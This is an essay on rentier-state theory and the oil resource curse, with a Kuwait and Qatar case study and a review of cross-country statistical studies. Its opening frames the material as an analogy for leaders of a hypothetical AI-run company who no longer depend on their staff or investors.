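# Rentier States, the Resource Curse and Automated AI Companies

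## Rents, taxes and why paying gives people a say

Rentier-state theory, from political science, holds that a government living on oil, minerals or other income from abroad needs less from its own people and therefore answers to them less. Scholars of the Middle East developed it to explain the oil monarchies of the Gulf and some of their neighbours. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to a hypothetical company in which AI systems do the research, engineering, sales and security and a few people direct them. If AI earned such a company's income, would its leaders become as unaccountable as the theory takes oil rulers to be? The comparison depends on a particular meaning of the word "rent" and on the older idea that people who pay taxes to a government get a say in it.

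### Rent and the rentier state

Economists use "rent" for income above what it takes to bring a resource or asset into use. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $10 to extract, including wages, equipment and an ordinary return for whoever financed the well. The owner would have pumped it for $10, so the other $60 is rent. If the price drops to $30, the rent drops to $20, but the extraction cost stays the same. Adam Smith made this point when he wrote that high or low wages and profits cause high or low prices, while high or low rent is an effect of those prices.

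*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) starts from Smith's remark. Hazem Beblawi, who then chaired Egypt's Export Development Bank, is concerned about economies where reward no longer depends on work and risk. He does not blame rent itself. Every economy has some, and hardly any income is pure rent, since even a rich oilfield takes work to find and run. He contrasts the rentier, who takes a share of the produce without helping to produce it, with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's entrepreneur, who innovates and bears risks.

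Economists in the early twentieth century used the phrase "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments outside Europe. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave it the current meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, where he defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments" (quoted in Ross (2001), *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). Besides oil rents, the political scientist Michael Ross lists the fees that Egypt collects from ships in the Suez Canal and the payments that states in the region receive for pipeline crossings, and he thinks foreign aid may count too.

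Beblawi's definition of 1987 is stricter. In Ross's condensed version it has three tests: outsiders pay the rent, the government receives the money directly, and few people take part in producing it. (Beblawi also requires that rents predominate in the economy, and leaves it to judgement when they do.)

Each test excludes something that might otherwise look like a rentier state. The rent must come from abroad because rent between residents only moves money around inside the country. Landlords can collect rent only if their tenants produce something, so a country with rich landlords must also have a productive class. Money from abroad can sustain an economy without one. The government must receive the rent, which excludes workers' remittances. Egyptians and Yemenis working abroad sent home a lot of foreign currency, but it went to private hands, at least initially. Finally, only a small part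 of the population can be involved in generating the rent. Beblawi's example is tourism, which may bring in foreign money because of a country's climate and scenery but doesn't make it a rentier state if most of the population works to earn that money.

The Arab oil states of the 1980s passed all three tests easily. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue, by Beblawi's figures, and employed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force.

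The "resource curse" is a related idea that people often confuse with the rentier state. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) defines it as the harm that wealth in natural resources does to a country's economy, society or politics, and traces the term in print to the geographer Richard Auty in 1993. The curse is a claim about the effects of resource wealth, while "rentier state" describes where a government's money comes from. Egypt can collect rents from a canal without any great mineral wealth. The United States, when Ross wrote, produced more oil per head than Nigeria, but its government did not depend on oil revenue. The political version of the curse, that resource wealth tends to harm the way a country is governed, is the relevant one for a comparison with company leaders, and rentier-state theory is one explanation of it.

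### The tax bargain

Beblawi writes that citizens who pay virtually no tax demand far less political participation. He supports this with the familiar view that democracy began as a fiscal arrangement, summed up as "no taxation without representation."

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) gave a rougher account of the same history in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, which compares the way European rulers built states to a protection racket. Rulers needed money to fight wars against their competitors. In the short run a ruler could conquer, sell what he owned or rob the rich. Over time he needed loans and regular taxes, and so he needed people who had wealth and would go on producing it. In an example from the historian Frederic Lane, a prince spends 50 million pounds on an army that holds off enemies and controls his subjects, collects 75 million in taxes, and keeps the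 remaining 25 million. Subjects resisted, which forced rulers to concede protection and limits on their own conduct. Tilly admits that the essay has "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better read as a statement of the idea than as proof.

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien turned the idea into a model, inspired by the rise of parliaments in western Europe. In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) argue that a government that wants revenue may do better by bargaining with the people it wants to tax than by simply taking the money. It defers to their policy preferences, and they become more willing to pay. Taxpayers get better terms as their assets become more mobile. The government has to persuade a merchant who can ship his stock to another port or hide his coin, whereas a farmer cannot move his field.

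One condition captures most of this. Let T be the income that a group supplies to a leader, w the share of it that the group could withhold, and C the cost to the leader of the concession the group wants. The leader concedes when

w × T > C.

The left-hand side is the group's withholding power: the income or service it could actually deny the leader, which gives him a reason to listen. For example, suppose merchants pay a king 80 a year and could withhold half of it, so w = 0.5. They want a council with a veto over new taxes, which would cost the king 15 a year. Refusing would cost him 40, so he concedes. Then foreigners start to buy the country's oil, the king lets most taxes lapse, and the merchants pay only 10 a year. They could still withhold half, but refusing would now cost him only 5, so he refuses.

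The numbers are invented and the condition simplifies the argument. When the merchants paid 80, they could get their council by threatening to withhold about a fifth of it. Once they pay 10, even threatening to withhold everything is not enough. A request that costs the king only 3 still succeeds, so under this theory we should expect oil rulers to grant small favours but refuse to share power. Landowners who paid 80 but could withhold only a tenth of it would not have got a council even before the oil, since 8 < 15.

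Oil changes the king's mind in this example only because he stops collecting taxes. If he sold oil and went on taxing the merchants at 80, he would still lose 40 by refusing them. So the argument works only if rulers with oil do let taxes fall, or if a given sum of tax matters less to a ruler who has plenty of other money. Both seem plausible to me, but evidence for one does little to support the other.

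C isn't fixed either, because a ruler who shares power gives up more once control of the government brings control of the oil money. And w rests on the assumption that the merchants act together, but the king loses very little if only one sails away.

### Doubts about the history

England is the standard example of the tax bargain, in which a weak king who needs money for war gives up power to get it. Boucoyannis (2015) argues in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* that historians' evidence on England contradicts this account, because English kings were already unusually strong when Parliament took shape in the thirteenth century. They ordered nobles to attend and penalised those who stayed away without leave. They also ordered towns and counties to send representatives, at local expense, with full power to bind the people at home. Representation began as a duty and only later became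 a right that people wanted. In France, local groups were independent enough to bargain hard over taxes and resist the king's demands, and no nationwide system of representation followed.

Her own explanation is that Parliament lasted because the crown could tax the nobility. Nobles who had to pay had a reason to attend the assemblies where the king set taxes, and eventually to limit his power. Where nobles escaped tax, assemblies weakened. This explanation still links paying with having a say, but the link depends mainly on whether the most powerful people pay, and much less on whether merchants can move their capital.

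Some evidence favours the older view. *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments* (Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer, 2017) uses data on 554 medieval English towns. Merchant towns were especially likely to win the right to collect their own taxes and run their own law enforcement, and towns with that right were much more likely than similar towns without it to be summoned directly to Parliament. This looks like a bargain that linked control over tax collection to representation, but the king issued the summons, so the finding does not settle who wanted the towns there.

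Boucoyannis also counts it against the bargaining story that regimes with parliaments ended up taxing more heavily per head. I am less sure that it counts against every version. If a ruler makes concessions to get people to pay more willingly, as in Bates and Lien, he hopes for higher revenue.

She accepts that bargaining may matter a great deal once representative institutions exist, and that is probably the safest conclusion to draw from the history. The withholding condition is more credible as an explanation of when a leader has reason to listen than of where parliaments come from, because a group that can hurt a leader may win only a tax exemption or a contract, not a lasting institution. The Middle East also gives reason for caution. Ross cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence, in the region's past or in the twentieth century, that taxes led people to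 demand an account of how the government spent them. Heavy taxation produced rural revolts, but these did not turn into pressure for democracy.

### Ross's three mechanisms

By 2001 the literature on rentier states contained so many claims about oil that it was hard to say what evidence would count against them. Ross sorted the claims into three mechanisms and tested them on data from 113 states. He found that both oil and other minerals were associated with less democracy.

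He calls the first the rentier effect, and it has three parts. One is the taxation effect, the tax bargain in reverse, in which people who pay little tax demand less say over government. The effect ought to work in both directions, and Ross mentions Laurie Brand's study of Jordan. She argued that pressure for political representation grew there in the 1980s after foreign aid and remittances fell.

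The spending effect is the use of rents to buy support and quiet opposition. Scholars have described this effect in Saudi Arabia and Libya, and in Mexico, where the oil boom of the 1970s helped prop up one-party rule. Every authoritarian government spends money this way if it can, but scholars argue that oil makes the budget unusually large and leaves the ruler unusually free in spending it. Beblawi adds that in the Gulf the state was also the employer of last resort, and nearly any citizen could reasonably hope for a government job. People with such jobs have something to lose by voicing complaints.

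The remaining part is group formation. A government with enough money can prevent the rise of independent businesses, associations and unions that might have organised a demand for rights. Ross's sources disagree about whether rulers intend this. Kiren Aziz Chaudhry holds that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civil institutions and set up compliant ones in their place. Ruth First, writing about Libya, saw no consistent policy against a local business class, but thought the state's own ventures left that class little room. Either way, w in the condition falls, because people who cannot organise cannot withhold much.

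The repression effect is the use of rents to pay for security forces. Ross gives the example of the Republic of Congo, where the government used the oil revenues of the 1990s to build up the army and train a special presidential guard. A ruler may do this because he can afford it, or because the resource itself has stirred up conflict, for instance when the oil lies under the land of an ethnic minority. The taxation effect assumes that people ask for less say in government, while the repression effect assumes that they want as much as anyone else but the government stops them. Either could explain a lack of protest, so it is hard to tell from that alone which is at work.

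The modernization effect works through society rather than the government. Modernization theorists hold that economic growth leads to democracy by bringing social changes, above all more education and more specialised work. Growth from oil may not bring these changes, because a country can get rich from oil while few of its people do skilled industrial jobs. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart observed that if wealth alone were enough, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies. He also thought that specialised skills give workers more bargaining power against elites, so this mechanism resembles the withholding condition, except that people withhold labour instead of money. Ross regards the three mechanisms as compatible, and all of them could operate in the same country at once.

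A chief executive collects no taxes, but several groups that a company relies on meet the condition of supplying something a leader needs and being able to stop. Staff supply their work and can leave. Investors supply money and can refuse to provide more. Suppliers provide what the firm cannot make for itself, which for an AI company includes chips, data centres and electricity. Customers provide revenue and can take their business elsewhere, but they fit the condition less neatly because they also resemble the foreign buyers of oil, whose money frees a ruler from depending on his subjects.

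## Kuwait and Qatar: rulers who stopped needing merchants

Kuwait closely resembles the invented example of the king and the merchants. Its rulers lived for generations off the trade of a few merchant families, then began to receive large sums for oil within a few years of the Second World War. In *State formation and oil*, the opening chapter of *Oil and Politics in the Gulf*, the political scientist Jill Crystal (1990) argues that the merchants of Kuwait and Qatar then left formal politics under a tacit arrangement with the rulers, "a trade of wealth for formal power".

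### What the merchants could withhold

The Al Sabah family has ruled Kuwait since about 1756, when the settlers there chose one of its members as their leader. According to Country Studies' *Ruling Family*, part of a US Library of Congress handbook on the Gulf states, the family picked each ruler in consultation with the leading merchants, and his main job was to deal with the Ottomans and the neighbouring tribes. His money came largely from the merchants' business, through customs on imports and a tax on pearling, and merchants lent to him when he ran short. In 1938 the customs duty was 5 per cent. *The Balancing Powers in Kuwait in the 1938 Majlis Movement* (Alebrahim, 2021) puts the pearl tax at a third of the government's annual revenue. The ruler also owned date gardens in Iraq, so even then some of his income did not depend on Kuwaitis.

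Merchants could refuse to pay, and they could also leave. Before oil, according to Crystal, whole Gulf tribes moved by camel and boat when trade failed. In the 1760s the Al Khalifa family quarrelled with the Al Sabah and left for Qatar and then Bahrain, which they still rule. Merchants could sail their pearling boats to another port, so they had the kind of mobile wealth that Bates and Lien argue gets taxpayers better terms from rulers.

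The merchants did have some influence over Kuwait's rulers. Mubarak, who ruled from 1896 to 1915, imposed a customs levy in 1899 and later a series of new taxes, but his son Jabir had to repeal some of the unpopular ones, as the history site Fanack recounts in *Mubarak al Sabah and the British Protectorate*. The merchants did not get a formal institution, however. Crystal writes that they reached the palace through marriage and the majlis, a gathering at which a host receives visitors. Mubarak had also signed a treaty in 1899 that gave Britain control of Kuwait's foreign policy in return for its support. Long before oil, the ruler had a backer whom the merchants could not easily influence.

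### The council of 1938

Ahmad al-Jabir, who ruled from 1921 to 1950, had promised to govern with a council. British officials reported in the *Administration Report of the Persian Gulf for the Year 1938* (India Office Records, 1939) that he did not consult even his own family. By then Japanese cultured pearls, the Depression and a long Saudi trade embargo had badly damaged the merchants' business. In 1934 Ahmad had granted an oil concession to the Kuwait Oil Company, which British and American firms controlled. The merchants expected the concession to bring in money and did not want the ruling family to keep it all. They also complained of corrupt courts, poor schools and the uneven distribution of state revenue, according to *Kuwait's Majlis Movement* (Qatar Digital Library). Some of the ruling family, led by Ahmad's cousin Abdullah al-Salim, took their side.

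In the summer of 1938 Ahmad gave way and allowed an election for a council. A committee of merchants drew up the list of voters, which had 320 names according to the council's secretary and 150 according to the British agent, a tiny part of the population either way. These voters elected fourteen members, who wrote a five-article constitution. It made the nation's elected representatives the source of all authority, gave the council power over the budget, and made any new treaty or concession invalid without the council's approval. Ahmad ratified it.

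The council ran the country for about six months. It abolished the pearl tax, founded a police force, built three schools and cancelled several local monopolies. It also wrote to the oil companies and asked Ahmad to tell foreign concession-holders that the council would now review their agreements. Britain had advised Ahmad to form a council, but only an advisory one. Once the council took an interest in oil, British officials feared for their concessions and went back to supporting Ahmad.

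In December Ahmad used Bedouin tribesmen to intimidate the council and dissolved it. Its supporters called a general strike, and merchants shut their shops. He agreed to a new election, this time for twenty seats, but fell out with the winners over the constitution and permanently closed the council in March 1939. Members went to prison for four years, and the crackdown killed two of their supporters.

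Alebrahim, who worked from the council's own minutes, thinks Crystal and others portray this too much as a contest between the ruler and the merchants. Many Shi'a of Iranian origin marched against the council, which had no Shi'i member, stopped Iranian immigration, and cancelled concessions that employed mostly non-Arab workers. Armed villagers and Bedouin came to Ahmad's aid, partly because his family had spent decades marrying into the villages and appointing their chiefs. The council also had supporters outside the merchant class, especially young people who had studied in Iraq. His correction matters for the withholding argument because the ruler could call on people who owed the merchants nothing.

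The Kuwait Oil Company found oil in 1938 but did not start production until 1946, so oil income cannot have defeated the council. The merchants withheld what they could, and Ahmad still refused them. One reason may be that the pearl slump and the council's own repeal of the pearl tax had left them with less revenue to deny him. Another is that the constitution would have taken most of his power, a far larger concession than a tax cut. The withholding condition also leaves out force, which decided the outcome in Kuwait.

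Kuwait partly supports Waterbury's objection that taxes in the Middle East rarely led people to demand representation. Mubarak's taxes led to the repeal of taxes but not to a parliament. When the merchants did ask for a parliament, a large part of what they wanted was control over future oil money, which would not come from them. The prospect of rent made them ask for more say, which is nearly the reverse of the taxation effect. Still, their trade had long financed the ruler, and one of their early acts was to abolish a tax. Kuwait is therefore better evidence that people who finance a ruler are well placed to press for representation than that paying tax makes people want it.

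### After the oil money arrived

The British Foreign Office's *Kuwait Development* (1954) gives the scale of the change:

| Year | Oil production (tons) | State income |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 800,000 | not given |
| 1950 | 17 million | £1.5 million |
| 1953 | 43 million | £60 million |

Between 1950 and 1953 oil production grew two and a half times and income forty times. If both income figures are right, most of the gain came from a higher payment per ton, which rose from roughly £0.09 in 1950 to £1.40 in 1953. A 5 per cent customs duty and a tax on pearls could not have raised anything like £60 million from a small trading town.

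This money went to Abdullah al-Salim, the cousin who had presided over the 1938 council. He ruled from 1950 to 1965 and spread the revenue widely, above all through education and health care. The government no longer needed the merchants' taxes or loans.

In Crystal's account the merchants did well out of this. They had lost in 1938, but the struggle gave them a sense of belonging together that later helped them pass on privileged access to oil wealth to their children and grandchildren. They in turn stopped pressing the political claims that they had once pressed harder than anyone. The merchants, who had once been able to threaten to cut off the ruler's income, now depended on him for income that he could threaten to cut off. This is the spending effect applied to a small, rich group, and it probably works better on them than on the public, because each family has more to lose.

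Nobody signed such a bargain, so Crystal infers it from what people did. The merchants had just suffered a defeat, which would also have made them quiet. The best evidence for a bargain is that they stayed rich, since a ruler who had merely beaten them would not have needed to share the money. The bargain was not permanent. After a later emir closed the National Assembly in 1986, merchants joined Islamists and former members of parliament in the Constitutional Movement of 1989–90, which called for the assembly's return.

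Comparing Qatar with Kuwait helps separate the effect of oil from the effect of earlier conditions. Qatar began exporting oil in 1949 at 2,000 barrels a day and reached a peak of 570,000 by 1973. Crystal's chapter on Qatar describes a ruler who, like Kuwait's, had depended on pearling and therefore on merchants, but Qatar had little other trade and a weaker merchant community. Oil led to similar economic and social policies in both countries, but Qatar's ruler dominated the merchants far more thoroughly, and his trouble came from his own large and quarrelsome family.

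Merchants in Kuwait and Qatar did not end up equally weak, even though oil left both groups with very little power to withhold what their rulers needed. This suggests that a group's strength when the ruler stops needing it affects the terms it gets afterwards. The evidence is limited to two countries, which also differed in other ways.

### Relatives in the ministries

The political scientist Michael Herb offered a rival explanation in his 1999 book *All in the Family*, arguing that the Gulf's ruling families kept power by sharing out government posts among their relatives. On his account, the Al Sabah began this in 1938, when they replaced merchants in the administration with family members, and other Gulf monarchies copied them. Relatives typically serve as prime minister and run the ministries of the interior, defence and foreign affairs. A prince who is passed over for the throne can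 get a ministry instead, which gives him a reason not to split the family.

Herb's strongest evidence is about which monarchies survived. Revolutions overthrew the monarchies of Iran, Iraq and Libya even though they had oil, while those of Jordan and Morocco survived without it. When he wrote, no family-run monarchy had fallen to revolution. Jordan is a weaker example than it looks, because Ross counts its pipeline fees, and possibly its foreign aid, as rents. But Iran, Iraq and Libya are strong evidence against the view that oil income is enough to keep a ruler in place.

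The timing in Kuwait also supports Herb's argument. The council had put its own supporters in charge of the police, the ports and the customs, so the fight of 1938 was partly about who held these posts, and the ruling family won it years before the oil money came. But oil greatly expanded family rule. A post would have been little compensation for a relative when the government had hardly any budget. The Library of Congress handbook describes relatives taking over many of the highest posts as the state bureaucracy grew, and living on a guaranteed state income that made them far wealthier than before.

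Herb mostly explains why the ruling family held together and kept the throne, while Crystal mostly explains why the merchants stopped asking for a share of power. His argument therefore seriously weakens the broad claim that oil keeps rulers in power, but does little to weaken Crystal's.

### An elected parliament on oil money

Kuwait fits rentier-state theory badly in one respect. Kuwaitis elected their first National Assembly in 1963, a decade after state income had reached £60 million. The ruler had no need to trade representation for taxes, so the theory would lead us to expect him to refuse an elected assembly.

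The 1938 council may be part of the explanation. Kuwaitis remembered it fondly, and Abdullah al-Salim, who introduced the Assembly, had been its president. Herb's later book *The Wages of Oil* (2014) emphasizes the danger of an Iraqi invasion, which made Kuwait's elite readier to share decisions with the public. Iraqi newspapers had been calling for the annexation of Kuwait since 1938. A ruler with a hostile neighbour needs his people's loyalty, which they can withhold however much oil he sells.

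The Assembly mattered, even though the emir could close it. He did so in 1976, restored it in 1980 and closed it again in 1986, and it returned only after the Iraqi occupation of 1990–91. Kuwait bans political parties, but TRT World's *Kuwait's Parliament dissolved again, new polls in coming months* describes its legislature as more influential than those of other Gulf monarchies, and friction with it led the prime minister to submit his government's resignation in January 2023. A defender of the theory could also say that the emir gave up little by allowing an Assembly he could close, but that argument could excuse almost any parliament in an oil state.

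The closures of Kuwait's parliament do not follow the oil price. The 1976 closure came after the large price rises of 1973–74, which fits the idea that money makes rulers bolder. But the 1986 closure came just after the price collapsed, and the Library of Congress handbook attributes it to tensions from the Iran–Iraq War.

In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad, dissolved the Assembly and suspended some articles of the constitution for up to four years. He said some people had tried to limit the emir's powers and that he would not let anyone misuse democracy to destroy the country, according to Mehr News Agency's report *Kuwait's parliament dissolved*. Javan Online, an Iranian news site, described the Assembly as still suspended in August 2026. That month the emir took the vote away from naturalised citizens, who had been able to vote 30 years after gaining citizenship, as Deutschlandfunk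 reported in *Kuwait entzieht eingebürgerten Bewohnern Wahlrecht* (2026). In September Kuwait's highest court sentenced many of the dissolved Assembly's members to prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026).

Oil funded the state for as long as the Assembly existed, so oil alone cannot explain why the emir closed the Assembly in 2024 rather than ten years earlier. But it helps explain why he could do so without worrying that taxpayers would stop paying. For a company, the case is mainly relevant to what early staff and investors can still ask for once its leader no longer needs their work or money.

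## Oil states since 1960: what the cross-country studies found

Kuwait and Qatar are small monarchies in a region where nearly every oil-rich government has been authoritarian since independence. A researcher who looks only at the Gulf therefore cannot separate the effect of oil from that of religion, culture or colonial history. Ross extended the question to the rest of the world in his 2001 article, and much of the later dispute over the resource curse is about whether his result was right.

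### What Ross estimated in 2001

Ross used data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country yearly from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of GDP, which for Kuwait was 46 per cent in 1995. He estimated how well oil exports predicted a country's score five years later. His regression allowed for income per head, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the year, and the country's earlier score.

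Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. When oil exports rose by one standard deviation, about 14 per cent of GDP, a country's democracy score fell by 0.49 points over five years. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. This is a moderate effect, since the standard deviation of the scores was 3.8 points.

Oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, which offsets some of the harm. Suppose a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 per head finds oil and starts exporting $10 billion of it a year, or $500 per head. Income rises to $2,220 per head, and oil exports make up 22.5 per cent of it. With Ross's coefficients, the oil lowers the country's democracy score by 0.0346 × 22.5 ≈ 0.78 points and the extra income raises it by 0.922 × ln(2,220/1,720) ≈ 0.24, a net loss of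 0.54. The net loss is 0.88 for a country that starts at $800 per head, and only 0.15 for one that starts at $8,000. Ross thought this fitted the cases of Norway and Britain, where large discoveries did no visible harm to democracy.

Exports of food and other farm products were not associated with less democracy. This supports the theory's emphasis on rent, because farming usually yields little rent, employs many people and brings more income to private producers than to the state. Ross also found that exports of other minerals harmed democracy about as much as oil did, but in his 2015 review he wrote that petroleum was the only resource researchers had consistently linked to less democracy.

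### Which mechanisms the data supported

Ross tested his mechanisms one at a time. If oil harms democracy partly because it lets rulers tax less, adding a measure of taxation to the regression should reduce oil's estimated effect. Each row below compares two regressions on the same countries, with and without the extra measure.

| Mechanism | Measure that Ross added | Estimated effect of oil |
|---|---|---|
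| Taxation effect | Taxes on goods, services, income and profits as a share of revenue | 17% smaller |
| Spending effect | Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7% smaller |
| Group formation | Government's share of the economy | unchanged |
| Repression effect | Military spending as a share of GNP | 6% smaller |
| Repression effect | Armed forces as a share of the labour force | 7% larger |

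The taxation effect had the strongest support. Countries that raised more of their revenue from these taxes were more democratic, but the link faded when Ross measured democracy two or three years after a change in taxes instead of one. He concluded that people respond to a tax rise right away or not at all. This seems to fit a public protesting a new tax better than one that has gradually come to expect less say because it has paid little tax for decades.

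The other results are weaker. Countries with bigger governments were less democratic, as the idea of group formation implies, but controlling for government size did not change the effect of oil. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, and ethnic tension did not explain the extra spending, but they did not clearly have more soldiers. For the modernization effect, Ross had data on specialised work for only about 76 countries. Most of his measures of specialised work were associated with more democracy, but oil had no significant effect in this smaller group, so he could not tell whether a lack of specialised work explained oil's effect in the larger sample.

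He called these results suggestive, which seems fair. After he allowed for taxes, more than four-fifths of oil's estimated effect remained. Part of the problem must be the data, since government consumption includes both teachers' salaries and the salaries of people the ruler hired to keep them quiet.

Theorists have since modelled a mechanism that Ross did not test, in which a ruler refuses to share power because oil has made holding office more valuable, rather than because he needs his subjects' taxes less. Either mechanism could produce a correlation between oil and autocracy, so the correlation alone cannot show which one is responsible.

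### Comparing each country with itself

In a footnote, Ross reported a result that anticipated the main objection to his article. When he gave every country its own baseline, a method called fixed effects, neither oil nor minerals had a statistically significant effect (one unlikely to arise by chance) on democracy. This method removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography or colonial past, by comparing the country only with its own average over time. Oil states might therefore have been less democratic for reasons unrelated to oil.

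Haber and Menaldo's central objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2007) was that earlier researchers had in effect assumed that Venezuela could have developed like Denmark if it had not found oil. They thought Colombia was a better comparison. The two had been a single country until 1830, and when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917, both were poor, racially stratified and authoritarian. Haber and Menaldo also collected figures on government revenue, going back to 1821 for Mexico and Venezuela, so that they could observe countries before and after oil. They found no general support for the claims that resources undermine existing democracies, block transitions to democracy or delay them.

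Haber and Menaldo's final article came out in 2011 and covered 1800 to 2006. Andersen and Ross (2014) describe it in detail in *The Big Oil Change*. Haber and Menaldo plotted resource income against democracy scores in 53 resource-reliant countries. In eight of them, more resource income seemed to go with less democracy. In 19 it went with more, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. In a fixed-effects regression on 163 countries, higher oil income went with slightly more democracy.

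Comparing a country with itself over time guards against a real error, but it discards much of the evidence on this question. The 2007 draft left out Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which were major producers before independence, and Oman, whose type of regime had not changed since independence. Excluding countries whose score never changes makes statistical sense, because a constant score cannot correlate with anything. But if oil keeps autocrats in power, a constant score is what we should expect. Ross reports that Wright and colleagues made a similar criticism of the 2011 article. They found that one crucial test excluded 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become a democracy.

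### The nationalizations of the 1970s

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's models on the same data and reached the opposite conclusion for recent decades. They pointed out that countries produced almost no oil for most of the 200 years. Mexico became the first to produce at least $100 of oil per head (in 2007 dollars) in 1918. Only four countries did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

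Until the late 1960s a handful of international companies, often called the Seven Sisters, also kept most of the rent. They owned or controlled the local firms that extracted the oil, signed contracts that favoured themselves, and used transfer pricing, which means setting the prices of sales between a company's own branches so that profit appears where the company wants it. In the 1970s, most often between 1973 and 1976, governments took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept less favourable terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Oil prices also rose steeply that decade.

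They therefore allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after about 1980, while keeping the fixed effects and Haber and Menaldo's other controls. Oil had a negative effect in the later period, and the result held whether they put the break in 1982, 1990 or at points in between.

The pattern also appears without a regression. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per head became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. From 1981 to 2002, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of these producers, and at five times the rate of countries that produced at least $500 per head. Ross had similarly found in a 2012 book that oil states and other states were equally likely to become democratic from 1960 to 1979, but that states without oil were almost three times as likely after 1979.

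The size of the effect is less certain. Over five years, a one-standard-deviation rise in oil income ($2,618 per head) lowers the score by 1 point out of 100 if the break is placed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is placed in 1984. Andersen and Ross thought even these figures were too low, because the averages include democracies, where oil seemed to have no effect. They calculated that oil accounts for 3 to 4.5 per cent of the variation over time in the scores of the countries it affected. So even if they are right, most of the movement towards or away from democracy in oil states had other causes.

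It is harder to show that nationalization caused the change. Andersen and Ross wrote that they could not prove it without better data on when each country took control, and the price rises of the 1970s would have made rulers richer even under the old contracts. Kuwait also doesn't fully fit this explanation, because oil made its ruler rich two decades before the main wave of nationalizations. A ruler of a small population could become independent of merchants with a fairly small share of the rent. The 1970s probably mattered more for countries with larger populations.

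*Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) suggests a different turning point, the end of the Cold War, and criticises earlier research for neglecting outside influences, including the major powers. One possible explanation is that rulers without oil had relied partly on aid from a superpower, which could withhold it and demand elections once the Cold War ended, while rulers with oil could ignore such demands. Andersen and Ross's tests do not rule this out. They found the largest effect with a break in the mid-1980s, before the Cold War ended, but any period that starts in 1984 also includes the 1990s, when many countries became democracies.

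### Levels and changes

Haber and Menaldo mostly test whether a country becomes less democratic after its oil income rises, while rentier-state theory is mainly about whether a ruler with a lot of oil income is likely to stay in power.

Suppose a ruler needs $3,000 of oil income per head to pay the army, hire his critics and keep taxes low. In one country oil income swings between $4,000 and $6,000, so the ruler has enough every year and survives. In another it swings between $200 and $600, so the ruler never has enough and eventually has to hold elections. If we look only at changes within the first country, swings of $2,000 seem to have no political effect, even though they are far larger than the second country's entire oil income. We see the effect only when we compare the two countries. Kuwait's closures of parliament did not follow the oil price, which is what we would expect if the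 level of oil income matters.

Comparing countries brings back the original worry that they may differ in more than oil. Andersen and Ross answered that a test of any treatment needs a control group. Haber and Menaldo's oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, which looks like evidence against a curse until they are compared with countries without oil, which became democratic much faster in the same years. It is also difficult to name a permanent feature of oil states that began to hold them back only around 1980.

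Short-run changes in oil income might also matter little for practical reasons. Most oil-rich governments save in good years and draw on savings or borrow in bad ones, so their budgets change less than their revenue. A ruler may also need several years of high income to build the offices and payrolls used to distribute money.

This defence is harder to make for the price rise of 1973. Oil stayed expensive for about a decade, so rulers had time to use the windfall. *Refining the Oil Curse*, by Liou and Musgrave (2013), uses the price rise as a natural experiment, because it suddenly turned several countries with undeveloped oil industries into states that relied on oil. Ross lists the article among four that found no link between changes in oil wealth and later changes in democracy.

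### Where the dispute stands

Ross concluded in his 2015 review that the case for an effect on autocracies was strong, and much of the evidence he collected supports it. He reports that Prichard and colleagues built a new data set on government revenue from natural resources, whereas earlier researchers had mostly used the value of production or exports. Prichard and colleagues found a large and robust effect on the survival of autocracies, though it was weaker for short-run changes than for levels.

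The review also argues against the idea that autocracy leads to oil rather than the reverse. Investors avoid badly governed countries, so those countries tend to explore less and pump more slowly. Rich democracies have attracted about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries. If oil had no political effect, we would expect to find less of it under autocrats, not more.

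*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013), a meta-analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 earlier studies, also found a negative link between oil and democracy that was large enough to matter. The link varied considerably between regions and between countries with different institutions. Pooling reduces the influence of any single odd result, but it cannot remove an error that most of the studies share, and many of them used similar data on the same countries.

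Researchers have continued to disagree since then. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and several statistical methods, and found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per head. But statistical work that fills in missing data, instead of dropping incomplete records as earlier researchers did, has favoured Andersen and Ross over Haber and Menaldo. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, argue that countries become more democratic when their oil production falls. This is useful evidence if it holds, because a country's religion and colonial history stay the same when production falls, so they can't explain the change. But Andersen and Ross are also the main defenders of the oil curse, so it would be good to see others confirm the result.

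In the most serious recent challenge, some political scientists argue that others have mistaken a regional pattern, produced by particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa, for a worldwide curse. Ross's first article gives this some support. When he controlled for whatever was peculiar to the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant.

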